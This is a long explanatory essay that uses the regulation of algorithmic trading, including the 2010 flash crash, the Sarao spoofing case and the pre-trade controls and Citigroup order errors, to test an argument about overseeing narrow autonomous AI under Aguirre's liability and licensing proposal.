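# Algorithmic trading rules as a model for overseeing narrow autonomous AI

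## Trading algorithms and the argument drawn from them

In algorithmic trading of shares, bonds, futures and other financial instruments, a computer sets at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. Most professional trading now involves it. The programs are narrow because they can only trade, and the fastest act without anyone's approval at speeds no person could follow. They can do great damage in minutes. After the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes, the United States and the European Union mostly imposed controls on trading algorithms instead of banning them.

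Lawmakers face a similar choice about other narrow AI systems that act on their own, such as self-driving cars. They can forbid these systems or permit them under conditions. Algorithmic trading offers more than a decade of evidence about what conditional permission achieves and where it fails.

### Orders, order books and the firms that handle them

An order is a commitment to buy or sell up to a given quantity of something at a given price or better. An exchange is a marketplace that receives orders and pairs buyers with sellers. Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010) report in *Limit order books* that more than half of the world's financial markets pair them using an order book, the set of all orders still waiting to trade. The bid is the highest price any waiting buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price any waiting seller will accept, and the spread is the gap between the two.

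When a new order arrives, the exchange's software looks for a waiting order on the other side at an acceptable price. If it finds one, the trade happens immediately at the waiting order's price. If not, the new order joins the book and stays there until a later order matches it or its owner cancels it. Traders call an order that joins the book a limit order and one that trades immediately a market order. A market order makes the trade certain but leaves the price uncertain. *Understanding Order Types*, a guide by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the example of an investor who sends a market order for 1,000 shares when the best offer is $3.00. The investor may get 500 shares at $3.00 and have to pay more for the other 500.

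Gould and colleagues illustrate the effect on prices with a small order book. The bid is $1.50 and the ask is $1.53. Buyers are waiting for two lots at $1.50, one at $1.49 and more at $1.48 (a lot is the smallest amount that can trade). Someone who sells four lots at once receives $1.50 for two of them, $1.49 for the next and $1.48 for the last. The bid drops to $1.48 and the spread widens from three cents to five, although no news about the asset has arrived. If the same seller had refused to go below $1.50, two lots would have traded and the other two would have waited in the book at $1.50, as the new ask. A faulty program can move a market in the same way on a larger scale. If it sends sell orders faster than new buyers arrive, the price falls, whatever the asset is worth.

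Most investors cannot send orders to an exchange themselves, so they use a broker, a firm that passes customers' orders on for execution. Some brokers also let clients send orders to an exchange electronically under the broker's trading code, an arrangement that EU law calls direct electronic access. This matters for oversight because an order under the broker's name may have been generated by another firm's program.

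The last participant is the market maker. *Market Centers*, another SEC guide for investors, defines it as a firm that "stands ready to buy or sell a stock at publicly quoted prices". A market maker sets its selling price above its buying price and earns the difference. In return, it gives other traders someone to deal with at any moment. It may end up holding many shares it does not want, and it may keep trading with people who know more about what the shares are worth.

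### What a trading algorithm decides

A trading algorithm can determine whether and when to send an order, its price and size, and how to manage it afterwards, for instance by changing the price or cancelling. How it trades depends on its purpose. A pension fund that sold a million shares at once would push the price down, so it may use an execution algorithm, which splits the order into small ones and sends them to the market over several hours. A market maker's algorithm posts a buying and a selling price and adjusts both as conditions change. An arbitrage algorithm looks for the same or closely linked assets at different prices, then buys the cheaper and sells the more expensive.

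Market making and arbitrage reward speed above almost everything else. When a price moves in one place, quotes elsewhere are briefly out of date. Fast firms send orders to trade against a stale quote while its owner tries to cancel it, and the first message to arrive wins. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races using failed messages as well as successful ones, because ordinary order book data omit the failures. The typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, at least twenty thousand times as long. Races happened about once a minute in each share of the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London market, and accounted for about 20 per cent of trading volume. Six firms had more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses. The data were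 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days on the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015, so the exact figures are dated, but they still show that nobody can approve such orders one by one.

Regulators have had reasons to tolerate algorithmic trading. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) says that algorithms have improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, more clearly for shares than for debt. It also cites studies in which some types of algorithmic trading made periods of unusual stress worse. A ban would therefore sacrifice benefits in normal conditions, and the case for controls is mostly about periods of stress.

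### How far the legal definition reaches

MiFID II, the EU financial markets directive that has applied since January 2018, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders "with limited or no human intervention". In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, interpreted those words very broadly in a briefing to national supervisors on how to apply them (ESMA, 2026).

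ESMA treats trading as algorithmic even if a trader must authorise each order before it goes out, as some firms require, because a computer has still determined the order's price, size or timing. On ESMA's reading, trading falls outside the definition only where people determine all the trading parameters. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is not covered, provided that no algorithm handles the execution. Nor is a simple router, which picks the venue for an order and changes nothing else, or software that confirms orders or processes completed trades. A "smart" router that sets other parameters as well is covered. ESMA remarks that professional trading without algorithms "can be considered an exception nowadays", and that firms trading with their own money are very likely to be in scope.

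Lawyers could dispute this, because the directive's definition covers trading with "limited or no" human intervention, and a trader who checks every order before it is sent intervenes more than that. ESMA relies on another part of the definition, which excludes systems that process orders without determining any trading parameters. If those are the only systems excluded, adding an approval step to a system that does determine parameters does not exclude it. The briefing is not binding, so a firm could still contest the point. ESMA wants a shared definition because it fears that firms will otherwise under-report their systems and leave them without the tests and controls the rules require. Outside the EU, Britain has kept the directive's wording almost unchanged, as the *algorithmic trading* entry in the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook shows.

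The legal category is therefore wider than what an AI researcher would call autonomous. It covers both a program that proposes orders for a trader to approve and one that sends thousands of orders with nobody watching each one. MiFID II also defines a narrower class, high-frequency algorithmic trading, by three features: equipment meant to minimise delay, such as computers housed next to the exchange's own; no human intervention in individual orders; and a very high rate of messages during the day. High-frequency systems are the closest to the systems discussed in the AI debate.

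### Why AI policy takes an interest

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that governments should prevent the building of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence and encourage AI tools that people can control. To distinguish between the two, Aguirre sorts systems by autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and the ability to adapt to new tasks), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre considers systems that are high in all three the most dangerous.

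Aguirre's proposal combines caps on computing power with liability and licensing. Under ordinary fault-based liability, someone who suffers harm must usually show that the developer was careless. For systems high in all three properties, Aguirre wants strict liability, which makes the developer liable for the harm however careful it was. The law already applies this standard to abnormally dangerous activities. Liability would also be joint and several, so all the responsible parties would be liable and would have to divide the shares among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. The aim is to make companies avoid such systems until they can show that they control them.

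A developer can avoid this regime through a safe harbour, a legal category in which ordinary, fault-based liability applies instead. Aguirre proposes one for systems that are weak (roughly, below human experts at their intended task), narrow (built for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks) or passive (barely able to act without direct human involvement). Systems that use little computing power, or that come with strong guarantees of safety and control, also qualify. In most cases, a public agency or an accredited auditor must first approve the developer's safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. Aguirre's example of a narrow but autonomous system is the self-driving car, which would remain under the considerable regulation it already faces but avoid the enhanced liability.

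Systems in a safe harbour would still face oversight. Aguirre writes that systems with two of the three properties carry higher risk and "will require major efforts to manage". Under the rules in an appendix, the developer of such a system would register it with a national authority before training it. Before releasing it, the developer would have to present a safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, along with independent audits. Systems with only one of the properties would need no permission for training, and the requirements for their release would depend on their use. Aguirre would also let a dangerous subject override this classification, as with an expert virology system. In the longer run, Aguirre would have regulation take over from liability, which Aguirre thinks is the wrong instrument for preventing large-scale harm to the public.

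The essay mentions trading only in passing, when the same appendix lists "financial trading bots" beside autonomous vehicles as examples of strong autonomy. It is less clear where these bots would fall in the scheme. Strong intelligence, for Aguirre, means matching human experts at whatever the system does best. A high-frequency market-making program arguably does so at its one task, which would give it two properties, autonomy and intelligence, and put it among the systems that need registration and audits. An execution program that sells a pension fund's shares in equal slices every few minutes would not meet that standard, and resembles the auction-bidding bot that Aguirre places among the least troubling kinds of AI.

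Some of these programs may not be AI. Aguirre reserves the term for systems that learn from data or experience, not programs that follow a list of instructions, and ESMA's definition of a trading algorithm covers both kinds. The EU's AI Act applies only to trading algorithms that meet its own definition of an AI system, and ESMA notes that the act does not currently treat AI-based trading as a high-risk use.

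### The argument to be tested

Aguirre's scheme depends on regulation being able to manage autonomous but narrow systems. The essay's precedents for regulating dangerous products include hazardous cargo, aircraft and medicines. Trading algorithms are a closer match because the dangerous product is itself software that acts without waiting for a person. The argument below is a reconstruction of what someone could build on that precedent; Aguirre does not make it in this form. In this argument, "added oversight" means permission to operate, conditional on controls, testing, records, supervision and liability.

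1. Trading algorithms are narrow, autonomous, superhumanly fast and able to do great harm.
2. States responded by adding oversight instead of prohibiting them.
3. The oversight has kept the harm tolerable.
4. Other high-consequence narrow AI systems resemble trading algorithms in the respects that made the oversight work.

Conclusion: added oversight, without prohibition, can contain those systems too.

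Each premise needs different evidence. Premise 1 describes the systems, and it fits a high-frequency program much better than one where a trader approves every order, though the law treats both as algorithmic trading. Premise 2 concerns what the rules contain, including any outright bans among the controls.

Premise 3 combines the claim that the harm since 2010 has been tolerable with the claim that oversight is the reason. Judging the first claim requires a measure of harm and a view of who has had to bear it. As for the second, markets might have stayed within bounds without the oversight, because firms that lose money through bad software have their own motive to fix it, or because no sufficiently bad accident has happened yet. A count of crashes cannot separate these explanations, but evidence that a particular control stopped a particular error, or failed to, can help.

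Extending the argument to other fields depends on premise 4. Trading algorithms and self-driving cars, for example, are both narrow and autonomous, but that does not show that these traits made trading governable. Oversight may have worked because of something about exchanges, or about money being the thing at risk, that roads and laboratories lack. Testing the premise requires identifying which features of trading each control relies on and checking whether other fields share them.

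The conclusion is only that oversight can contain such systems, and a state could still apply it badly. It is also limited to narrow AI. Aguirre's case for prohibiting systems that are at once autonomous, general and highly capable needs separate support, regardless of how well the trading rules have worked.

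## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash lasted about 36 minutes and involved execution algorithms, high-frequency market makers and arbitrage programs. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, investigated it with the SEC. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the agencies released preliminary findings within two weeks and a final joint report on 30 September 2010, and an advisory committee made recommendations in February 2011. The joint report is still the standard account, although economists disagree with parts of its explanation.

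The crash began in E-mini futures, contracts worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large US companies, or a little over $50,000 each in May 2010. Investors use them to bet on the whole share market or to hedge, offsetting possible losses on shares they want to keep. E-minis trade only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), in a fully electronic order book. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research finding that the E-mini did more than any other US share-index product to set prices for the market as a whole, so a sudden fall in its price was likely to spread to individual shares.

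### From 2:32 to 3:08

Share prices were already falling that day because of fears about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down about 2.5 per cent. Buy orders in the E-mini book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year. The company used an execution algorithm that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale on this scale, the company had combined manual orders with algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

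At first, the algorithm sold to high-frequency firms and other intermediaries, to investors who wanted to hold the contracts, and to arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis while selling shares, or units of SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the same index. Their sales spread the fall to the share market. The high-frequency firms keep only small positions, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had just bought. The price fell by roughly 3 per cent in those four minutes.

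With few other buyers left, the high-frequency firms began to trade mainly with one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, yet as a group they bought only about 200 more than they sold. The joint report called this a "hot potato" effect. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent in those seconds. By 2:45:28, waiting buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, worth about $58 million. This was less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. In an earlier version of the same paper, released in 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues put the E-mini's total fall since 2:32 at 5.1 per cent.

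At that moment an automatic safeguard at the CME stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had designed it for cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. One stop order can push the price down far enough to set off the next. The safeguard paused trading if a cascade would have carried the E-mini's price outside a range of six index points in either direction. Traders could still send, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no orders were executed. An auction like the one that opened each trading day then set the price at which trading resumed.

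Prices steadied when trading restarted at 2:45:33, and the E-mini rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. The large seller sold faster after the pause, even as the price rose. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, at some 2,600 a minute, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, at roughly 7,000 a minute. The recovery must therefore have come from returning buyers. The timing suggests that the pause helped them return, but one episode is not enough to show that they would have stayed away without it.

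Many individual shares and exchange-traded funds kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had built their own pauses into their trading systems so that staff could check conditions after an unusual price move, and these pauses took effect at about the same time. Some firms came back with much wider spreads, and others left the market. Falling prices also triggered stop orders from ordinary investors, which reached order books with hardly any buyers. Some of these orders executed against stub quotes, which were prices such as one cent that market makers posted only to meet a formal duty to quote and never expected to trade at.

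Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from the securities' 2:40 prices. Some were at a penny or less and others at $100,000. The Dow was down nearly 1,000 points on the day at its lowest. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its earlier price and most shares had recovered. Even in the worst 20 minutes, over 98 per cent of the shares traded changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

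### How volume fed the sale

The mutual fund company's algorithm used trading volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb. Volume is a poor measure when traders keep reselling the same contracts, because each resale adds to volume even if no new investor has agreed to hold them.

Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute and an algorithm sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume. In its first minute it sells 900. If the buyers keep those contracts, total volume for that minute is 10,900, and the algorithm sells 981 in the second minute. Its sales soon level off at 989 a minute.

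Now suppose that fast firms resell each of those contracts five times within the minute. Counting the original sale, each contract trades six times, so the 900 contracts produce 5,400 trades. Volume rises to 15,400, so the algorithm sells 1,386 contracts in the second minute, which leads to still more resales. The table shows how quickly sales grow in each case.

| Resales of each contract | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Level at which sales settle |
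|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | 989 |
| Five | 900 | 1,386 | 1,648 | 1,790 | 1,957 |
| Ten | 900 | 1,791 | 2,673 | 3,546 | 90,000 |

If *r* is the number of resales, each contract sold in one minute adds 0.09 × (1 + *r*) contracts to the algorithm's sales in the next. The sales eventually settle if that figure stays below one. It exceeds one when *r* is greater than about 10.1, and the sales then keep growing until the order is complete. This can happen without a fault in the algorithm or any intention by the fast firms to push the price down.

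In the real market, volume also rose because frightened investors were trading more, and no trader resells every contract the same number of times. But the conditions for the feedback existed. During the 36 minutes of the crash, E-mini volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, and in the last seconds before the pause, the high-frequency firms traded about 135 contracts for every one they added to their holdings.

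### The dispute over causes

The joint report treats the large sale as the trigger and the behaviour of other programs as the reason it did so much damage. In its response, the exchange objected, pointing out that the price fell fastest in the three and a half minutes before the pause, when the seller accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales (CME Group, 2010). The seller's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of E-mini volume that day.

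The 5 per cent figure weakens the official account less than it seems to. An algorithm that sells 9 per cent of the *previous* minute's volume has a smaller share of the current minute's volume whenever volume is rising. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, its share is 4.5 per cent. By the steepest part of the fall, the algorithm had also been selling for about ten minutes and had already used up some of the buyers. But the figure does show that other traders did most of the selling during that part of the fall, so the sale cannot be the whole explanation.

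*Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* addresses the objection that the sale was too small to have caused the crash. It compares 2010 with four other episodes, including the crashes of 1929 and 1987, and measures each in "business time", a clock that runs at the pace of each market. On that measure, imbalances between buyers and sellers that look small as a share of volume were exceptional, and large enough to have caused the crashes. This supports the view that the sale was dangerous because of its speed, as the earlier five-hour sale also suggests.

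Kirilenko and colleagues studied the role of the fast firms using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010, with codes identifying the accounts on both sides. They used only trading on the three days before the crash to pick out, from more than 15,000 accounts, those that bought and sold all day while holding little. They called the 16 most active of these High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers.

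The two groups together never held more than about 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. As prices fell, long-term sellers sold nearly 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The intermediaries could not have absorbed that difference without abandoning their normal way of trading. Most of the contracts went to other traders, many of them probably arbitrageurs who were selling shares at the same time.

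Kirilenko and colleagues compared second-by-second changes in the 16 high-frequency accounts' holdings with changes in price. They found that these accounts traded during the fall much as they had on the preceding days, while Market Makers' behaviour changed. But the high-frequency accounts' usual trading was hard on slower traders. On the three earlier days, they made 34 per cent of the sales that hit waiting buy orders, but 55 per cent of the last 100 such sales before the best buying price dropped. They tended to take the last available contracts at the old price just before it moved, and they did much the same on 6 May.

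The two versions of the paper differ on whether this made the crash worse. The 2014 draft states that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but exacerbated it, by taking the last waiting buy orders and selling off their holdings as buyers disappeared. The published version reports only that their sale of about 2,000 contracts "coincided with" further large price falls, and notes that comparing holdings with prices does not show cause and effect. The draft's stronger claim is plausible, because 2,000 contracts was almost twice what all the waiting buyers wanted at the bottom. But in a falling market, sales lower prices and lower prices prompt more sales, and trading records alone do not separate the two effects.

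The joint report drew partly on a preliminary version of the study, one of whose authors then worked for the CFTC, so the agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it would be if the investigations had been separate. After the first results came out, the CFTC closed academic access to the data. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, this prevented them from directly estimating how much the fast firms' behaviour cost the market makers.

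Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, argue that arbitrage between venues broke down. Arbitrage normally passes some of the heavy selling in the E-mini on to SPY, so buyers in both markets absorb it. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller has only the buyers in its own market, and the price there must fall further to attract them. An INSEAD Knowledge article about the research reports that share prices diverged across venues just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash.

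Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. Falling prices and nervous traders could themselves have caused the arbitrage to fail, although the order in which shares crashed is some evidence against this. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, found that measures of how widely trading was split among venues helped to explain the extreme price moves. This finding fits the second stage of the crash better than the first, because the E-mini trades on only one venue.

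The fragmentation research is mostly compatible with the official account. According to the joint report, arbitrageurs spread the selling from futures to shares. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the damage grew when this arbitrage failed, which could have happened at a different moment in the same half-hour.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao at the request of US prosecutors. Sarao traded E-minis alone from a family home in west London. The charges included spoofing, which US law now forbids by name. Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel before they trade, in order to mislead others about supply or demand. For example, a trader can display large sell orders to frighten others into lowering their prices, buy from them at the lower prices and then cancel the sell orders.

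According to the CFTC, Sarao used a program that kept several large sell orders a little above the lowest asking price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they almost never traded. On 6 May 2010 the program ran for more than two hours immediately before the steep fall and put close to $200 million of selling pressure on the market. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in January 2020 a court in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

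The guilty plea does not establish what caused the crash, since neither offence requires a crash. Sarao's displayed orders may have added to an imbalance that was already making buyers cautious, but they are unlikely to have been the main cause. They were worth about a twentieth of the mutual fund company's sale, and unlike that sale they used up almost no buy orders, because they did not trade. Sarao also used similar methods on many other days when nothing comparable happened. The joint report had explained the crash without mentioning Sarao. Investigators with access to the trading records either missed the spoofing or did not think it important, which is a reason for some caution about the official reconstruction.

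### Which trades the exchanges cancelled

That evening the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel share trades at prices more than 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. They acted under existing rules on "clearly erroneous" trades. The cancellations restored the parties' earlier positions and spared losses to many small investors whose stop orders had sold shares for almost nothing.

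The threshold left others with large losses. If a share stood at $50 at 2:40, an investor whose stop order sold it at $19, 62 per cent lower, got it back, but one who sold at $21, 58 per cent lower, got nothing back.

Cancellation also created a risk for the buyers who could have stopped the fall. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 shares at $19 and sold them ten minutes later at $48. The exchange cancels the purchase but lets the sale stand, so the trader owes 1,000 shares and must buy them at the current price. If that is $50, the trader loses $2,000 instead of making $29,000. Traders who fear this have a reason to stay out of a collapsing market. Many told the investigators that the exchanges had chosen the 60 per cent figure through an opaque process. If the threshold were announced in advance, some investors would still lose because of where it was set, but buyers would know which trades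 would stand.

### Programs that worked as designed

According to the official account, the crash could have happened without any program malfunctioning. The execution algorithm followed its instructions to sell 9 per cent of volume. The high-frequency programs kept their holdings small, the arbitrage programs traded on price differences, and stop orders sold when prices reached the chosen level. Trading firms' automatic pauses were safety measures that protected each firm using them, but when many firms paused at once, the rest of the market lost the buyers it relied on. Sarao's program was unlawful, but it also worked as he intended.

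In the 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues describe the joint report and their own paper as showing how unrelated algorithms in different parts of the market can set off a systemic event. Testing programs individually is therefore less reassuring. A test of the execution algorithm in an ordinary market would have shown that it sold at the intended rate. Finding the danger would have required simulating fast firms reselling the contracts and buyers withdrawing, and no firm knows how its competitors' programs will respond.

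One firm could nevertheless have seen some of the danger. The mutual fund company chose an algorithm with no price limit for an exceptionally large order on a volatile day. A rule to stop selling after prices fell by, say, 2 per cent would have interrupted the feedback, and the company could have set it without knowing anything about other firms' programs. Controls on single firms can therefore help even when the harm comes from interaction between firms' programs, as long as they limit what a program may do in abnormal conditions. But if these controls make every firm withdraw at once, they can add to the problem, and only someone who can stop the whole market can prevent that.

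In a June 2010 survey of US retail financial advisers, over 80 per cent blamed the volatility mainly on "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading". Calls for stricter rules or a ban on high-frequency trading followed. A ban would not have covered the program that began the large sale, which was an ordinary execution algorithm, and it would have removed some of the first buyers of the contracts that program sold. The 2014 draft instead recommends brief pauses with an orderly reopening, like the five-second pause at the CME. After the crash, US regulators introduced halts for individual shares, which had no such common pause on 6 May.

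## Limits that stop an order before it reaches the market

Pre-trade controls are automatic checks that can stop a single order before it reaches an exchange, whereas a market-wide pause begins only after prices have moved. In the United States, the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to run these checks. In the EU, they are required by RTS 6, the detailed standard under MiFID II for firms that trade by algorithm. Both rules specify the kinds of limit a firm must have but let the firm set the numbers. In two well-documented failures, at Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, the firms had checks, but some limits were missing and others were far too high.

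### The end of unfiltered access

Before the US rule, clients could send orders under a broker's trading code in two ways. Under "direct market access", the orders passed through the broker's systems first. Under "sponsored access", they went straight to the exchange, sometimes with no checks at all, which traders called "naked" access. Clients could save time and fees this way and keep their strategies confidential. The broker was legally responsible for every order under its code, but it might not know what the client was doing. According to the SEC (2010), some brokers simply relied on their clients' assurances that they had suitable controls.

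A fast trading program could send more than 1,000 orders a second. The SEC calculated that if one malfunctioned and kept sending orders for 300 shares at $20 each, and nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The SEC had proposed the rule in January 2010, more than three months before the flash crash. The rule would not have prevented the crash, which began in E-mini futures, because it covers only securities, such as shares, options and bonds. Even a similar rule for futures would probably have let the large sale through, because the mutual fund company meant to sell 75,000 contracts and held enough shares to justify the hedge. Pre-trade controls mainly guard against a firm sending orders it did not intend or cannot pay for.

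### One order through the US checks

Suppose a hedge fund's program sends a broker an order to buy 3,000 shares at $20 each. The broker's system must first confirm that the order comes from an authorised person or system and that neither the broker nor the fund is barred from trading that share.

The next check is the credit threshold, a ceiling that the broker sets in advance on the client's total exposure. If the ceiling is $10 million and the fund has already used $9.95 million, the new order would take it to $10.01 million, so the system must reject it even though nothing is wrong with the order itself. When a broker trades with its own money, a capital threshold does the same job. These ceilings protect the broker and the firms that deal with it from losses the broker could not cover. They do little to stop a mistaken order from a client with plenty of unused credit.

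The broker therefore needs separate checks for errors. It must reject orders that exceed suitable limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. These checks should stop the fund's order if a slip has turned 3,000 shares into 3 million, if it is priced at $200 when the market price is $20, or if the same order arrives for the hundredth time in a second.

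The broker must keep all these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It cannot leave them to the fund, whose own software may be what has failed. A narrow exception lets the broker assign a particular check to a client that is itself a registered broker and is better placed to carry it out, usually because it knows the final customer. The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must answer for them by certifying every year that they comply with the rule and that the review took place.

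Brokers have had to comply with the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, since July 2011, and its main duties are still the same. In June 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal a different rule, Rule 611. That rule requires brokers and exchanges to send orders to the venue with the best quoted price, according to The TRADE's *SEC eyes market structure shake-up with key Regulation NMS amendments* (2026). The market access rule contains an exemption for brokers that forward orders between venues to comply with Rule 611. The proposal would therefore also amend Rule 15c3-5, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026). Such changes would adjust the exemption without weakening the broker's duty to filter orders.

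### The European list

RTS 6, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), lists the required checks in more detail. Article 15 begins with price collars, which block or cancel orders priced outside a set range. The firm must set ranges for different instruments and apply them to single orders and over a period of time.

The firm must also limit the value and the volume of each order. It needs both because share prices vary so much. A value limit of €1 million would allow an order for 5 million shares at 10 cents each, which a volume limit could stop. A further limit caps the number of messages sent to submit, change or cancel orders. This protects exchanges from a program that floods them with messages, even if it makes few trades.

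The last check on the list is a throttle on repeated execution. It counts how many times a trading strategy has run and, after a set number, switches the system off until a designated staff member turns it back on. The throttle can catch a fault that the other checks miss because each order looks normal. In the SEC's example, each order is worth $6,000 and would pass any reasonable limit on price or size. A throttle set at 500 repetitions would stop the program after half a second, limiting the total sent to $3 million of orders instead of $720 million.

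Article 15 also requires limits on the firm's market and credit risk, based on factors such as its capital and experience. Every order counts towards the limits as soon as the firm sends it, so a fast program cannot exceed them by sending orders faster than they are counted. The firm may override a block only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, and only if the risk management function verifies the decision and a designated person authorises it.

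Under Article 20, a firm that gives clients direct electronic access must run the same kinds of check on their orders, separately from any checks the clients run. In the hedge fund example, the order would pass through both the fund's checks and the access provider's. The provider may use software from another company or from the exchange, but only the provider may set or change the limits. Clients whose orders bypass the provider's trading systems must face limits as strict as those for other clients. The provider must also be able to block all of a client's orders. Europe thus closed the same gap as the United States, and it also requires the provider to investigate each client's systems, finances and disciplinary history before access begins.

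### Hard blocks, soft blocks and sliced orders

A hard block is a limit that a trader cannot override, while a soft block produces a warning that the trader can dismiss. RTS 6 uses neither term, but ESMA explained how they fit the regulation in its February 2026 guidance. Firms must have hard blocks to comply with Article 15. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks at lower thresholds, so that a trader receives a warning before reaching the hard limit.

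ESMA counts a limit as a hard block only if neither the trader nor the trading desk can lift it. Stopping the order for a moment is not enough. Traders also may not get around the limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. A trader who wants to send an order is poorly placed to judge whether the limit on it is too strict, so any change to the limit must involve the firm's risk management and compliance functions. A third party's consent is not enough without a thorough review of the limit first.

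Soft blocks work only if the trader pays attention to them, so ESMA recommends that firms require some effort to dismiss them, such as retyping the order details. Repeated warnings should also alert the staff who monitor trading.

Execution algorithms split a large "parent" order into small "child" orders, which creates another gap if a firm checks only the child orders. If the firm limits each child order to €1 million, a mistaken parent order for €500 million, cut into 5,000 pieces of €100,000, would pass every check. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to the parent order as well as to each child. Firms should also add up the child orders as they go out, because a faulty algorithm could keep sending them after it has completed the parent order.

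A fault at Citigroup's London trading business shows how many orders such a loop can send before anyone stops it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms, later fined the business over its trading controls. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) says that in January 2021 staff asked to have some checks removed from one system because another system already made them. Because of a software bug, this also switched off the check for duplicate child orders, along with checks on volume and price. In May 2021 the system began sending orders in one share at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed, and by the time staff stopped the parent order, the system had generated 1,066,493 child orders. The monitoring staff had seen nothing because the disabled checks raised no alerts.

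### The $444 billion basket

The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes a much larger error a year later. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a client asked the same business to sell futures on a world share index. A trader prepared to hedge part of the resulting exposure by selling $58 million of European shares in a basket, a group of orders in many different shares sent together.

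The tool that traders often used to build such baskets was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the desk's order-entry system. The system accepted either a sum of money or a number of units of an index. The trader entered 58 million in the box for units, when the correct number would have been about 7,550. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, and the system created 349 orders worth $444 billion in total.

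The trader then checked a field that normally showed the basket's value, which was the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, and the system had used minus one as the price. The field therefore showed minus 58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

At 8:56 a pop-up window appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 came from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks. The trader could have cancelled the whole basket but overrode the soft warnings without reading the full list. One of the soft limits was set at $100 million for the value of the whole basket. Because of the missing price, the warning for that limit showed only that the system could not find the value, and it appeared at the bottom of the list.

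The hard blocks still worked. One stopped any order worth more than $2 billion, and another stopped any order for more than 200 million shares. Together they removed 58 orders worth a total of $248 billion. A final window showed a value of about $196 billion for the remaining basket, and the trader clicked "OK".

The orders then went to Citigroup's electronic trading system, which rejected seven of them, worth about $7 billion, because data was missing and some markets were closed for a holiday. This brought the total stopped to $255 billion. The remaining $189 billion of the basket went to an algorithm designed to spread the sale over the rest of the day, following each share's usual pattern of trading volume.

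| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7bn |
| Passed to the algorithm | 284 | $189bn |
| Suspended after starting to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Shares actually sold | | $1.4bn |

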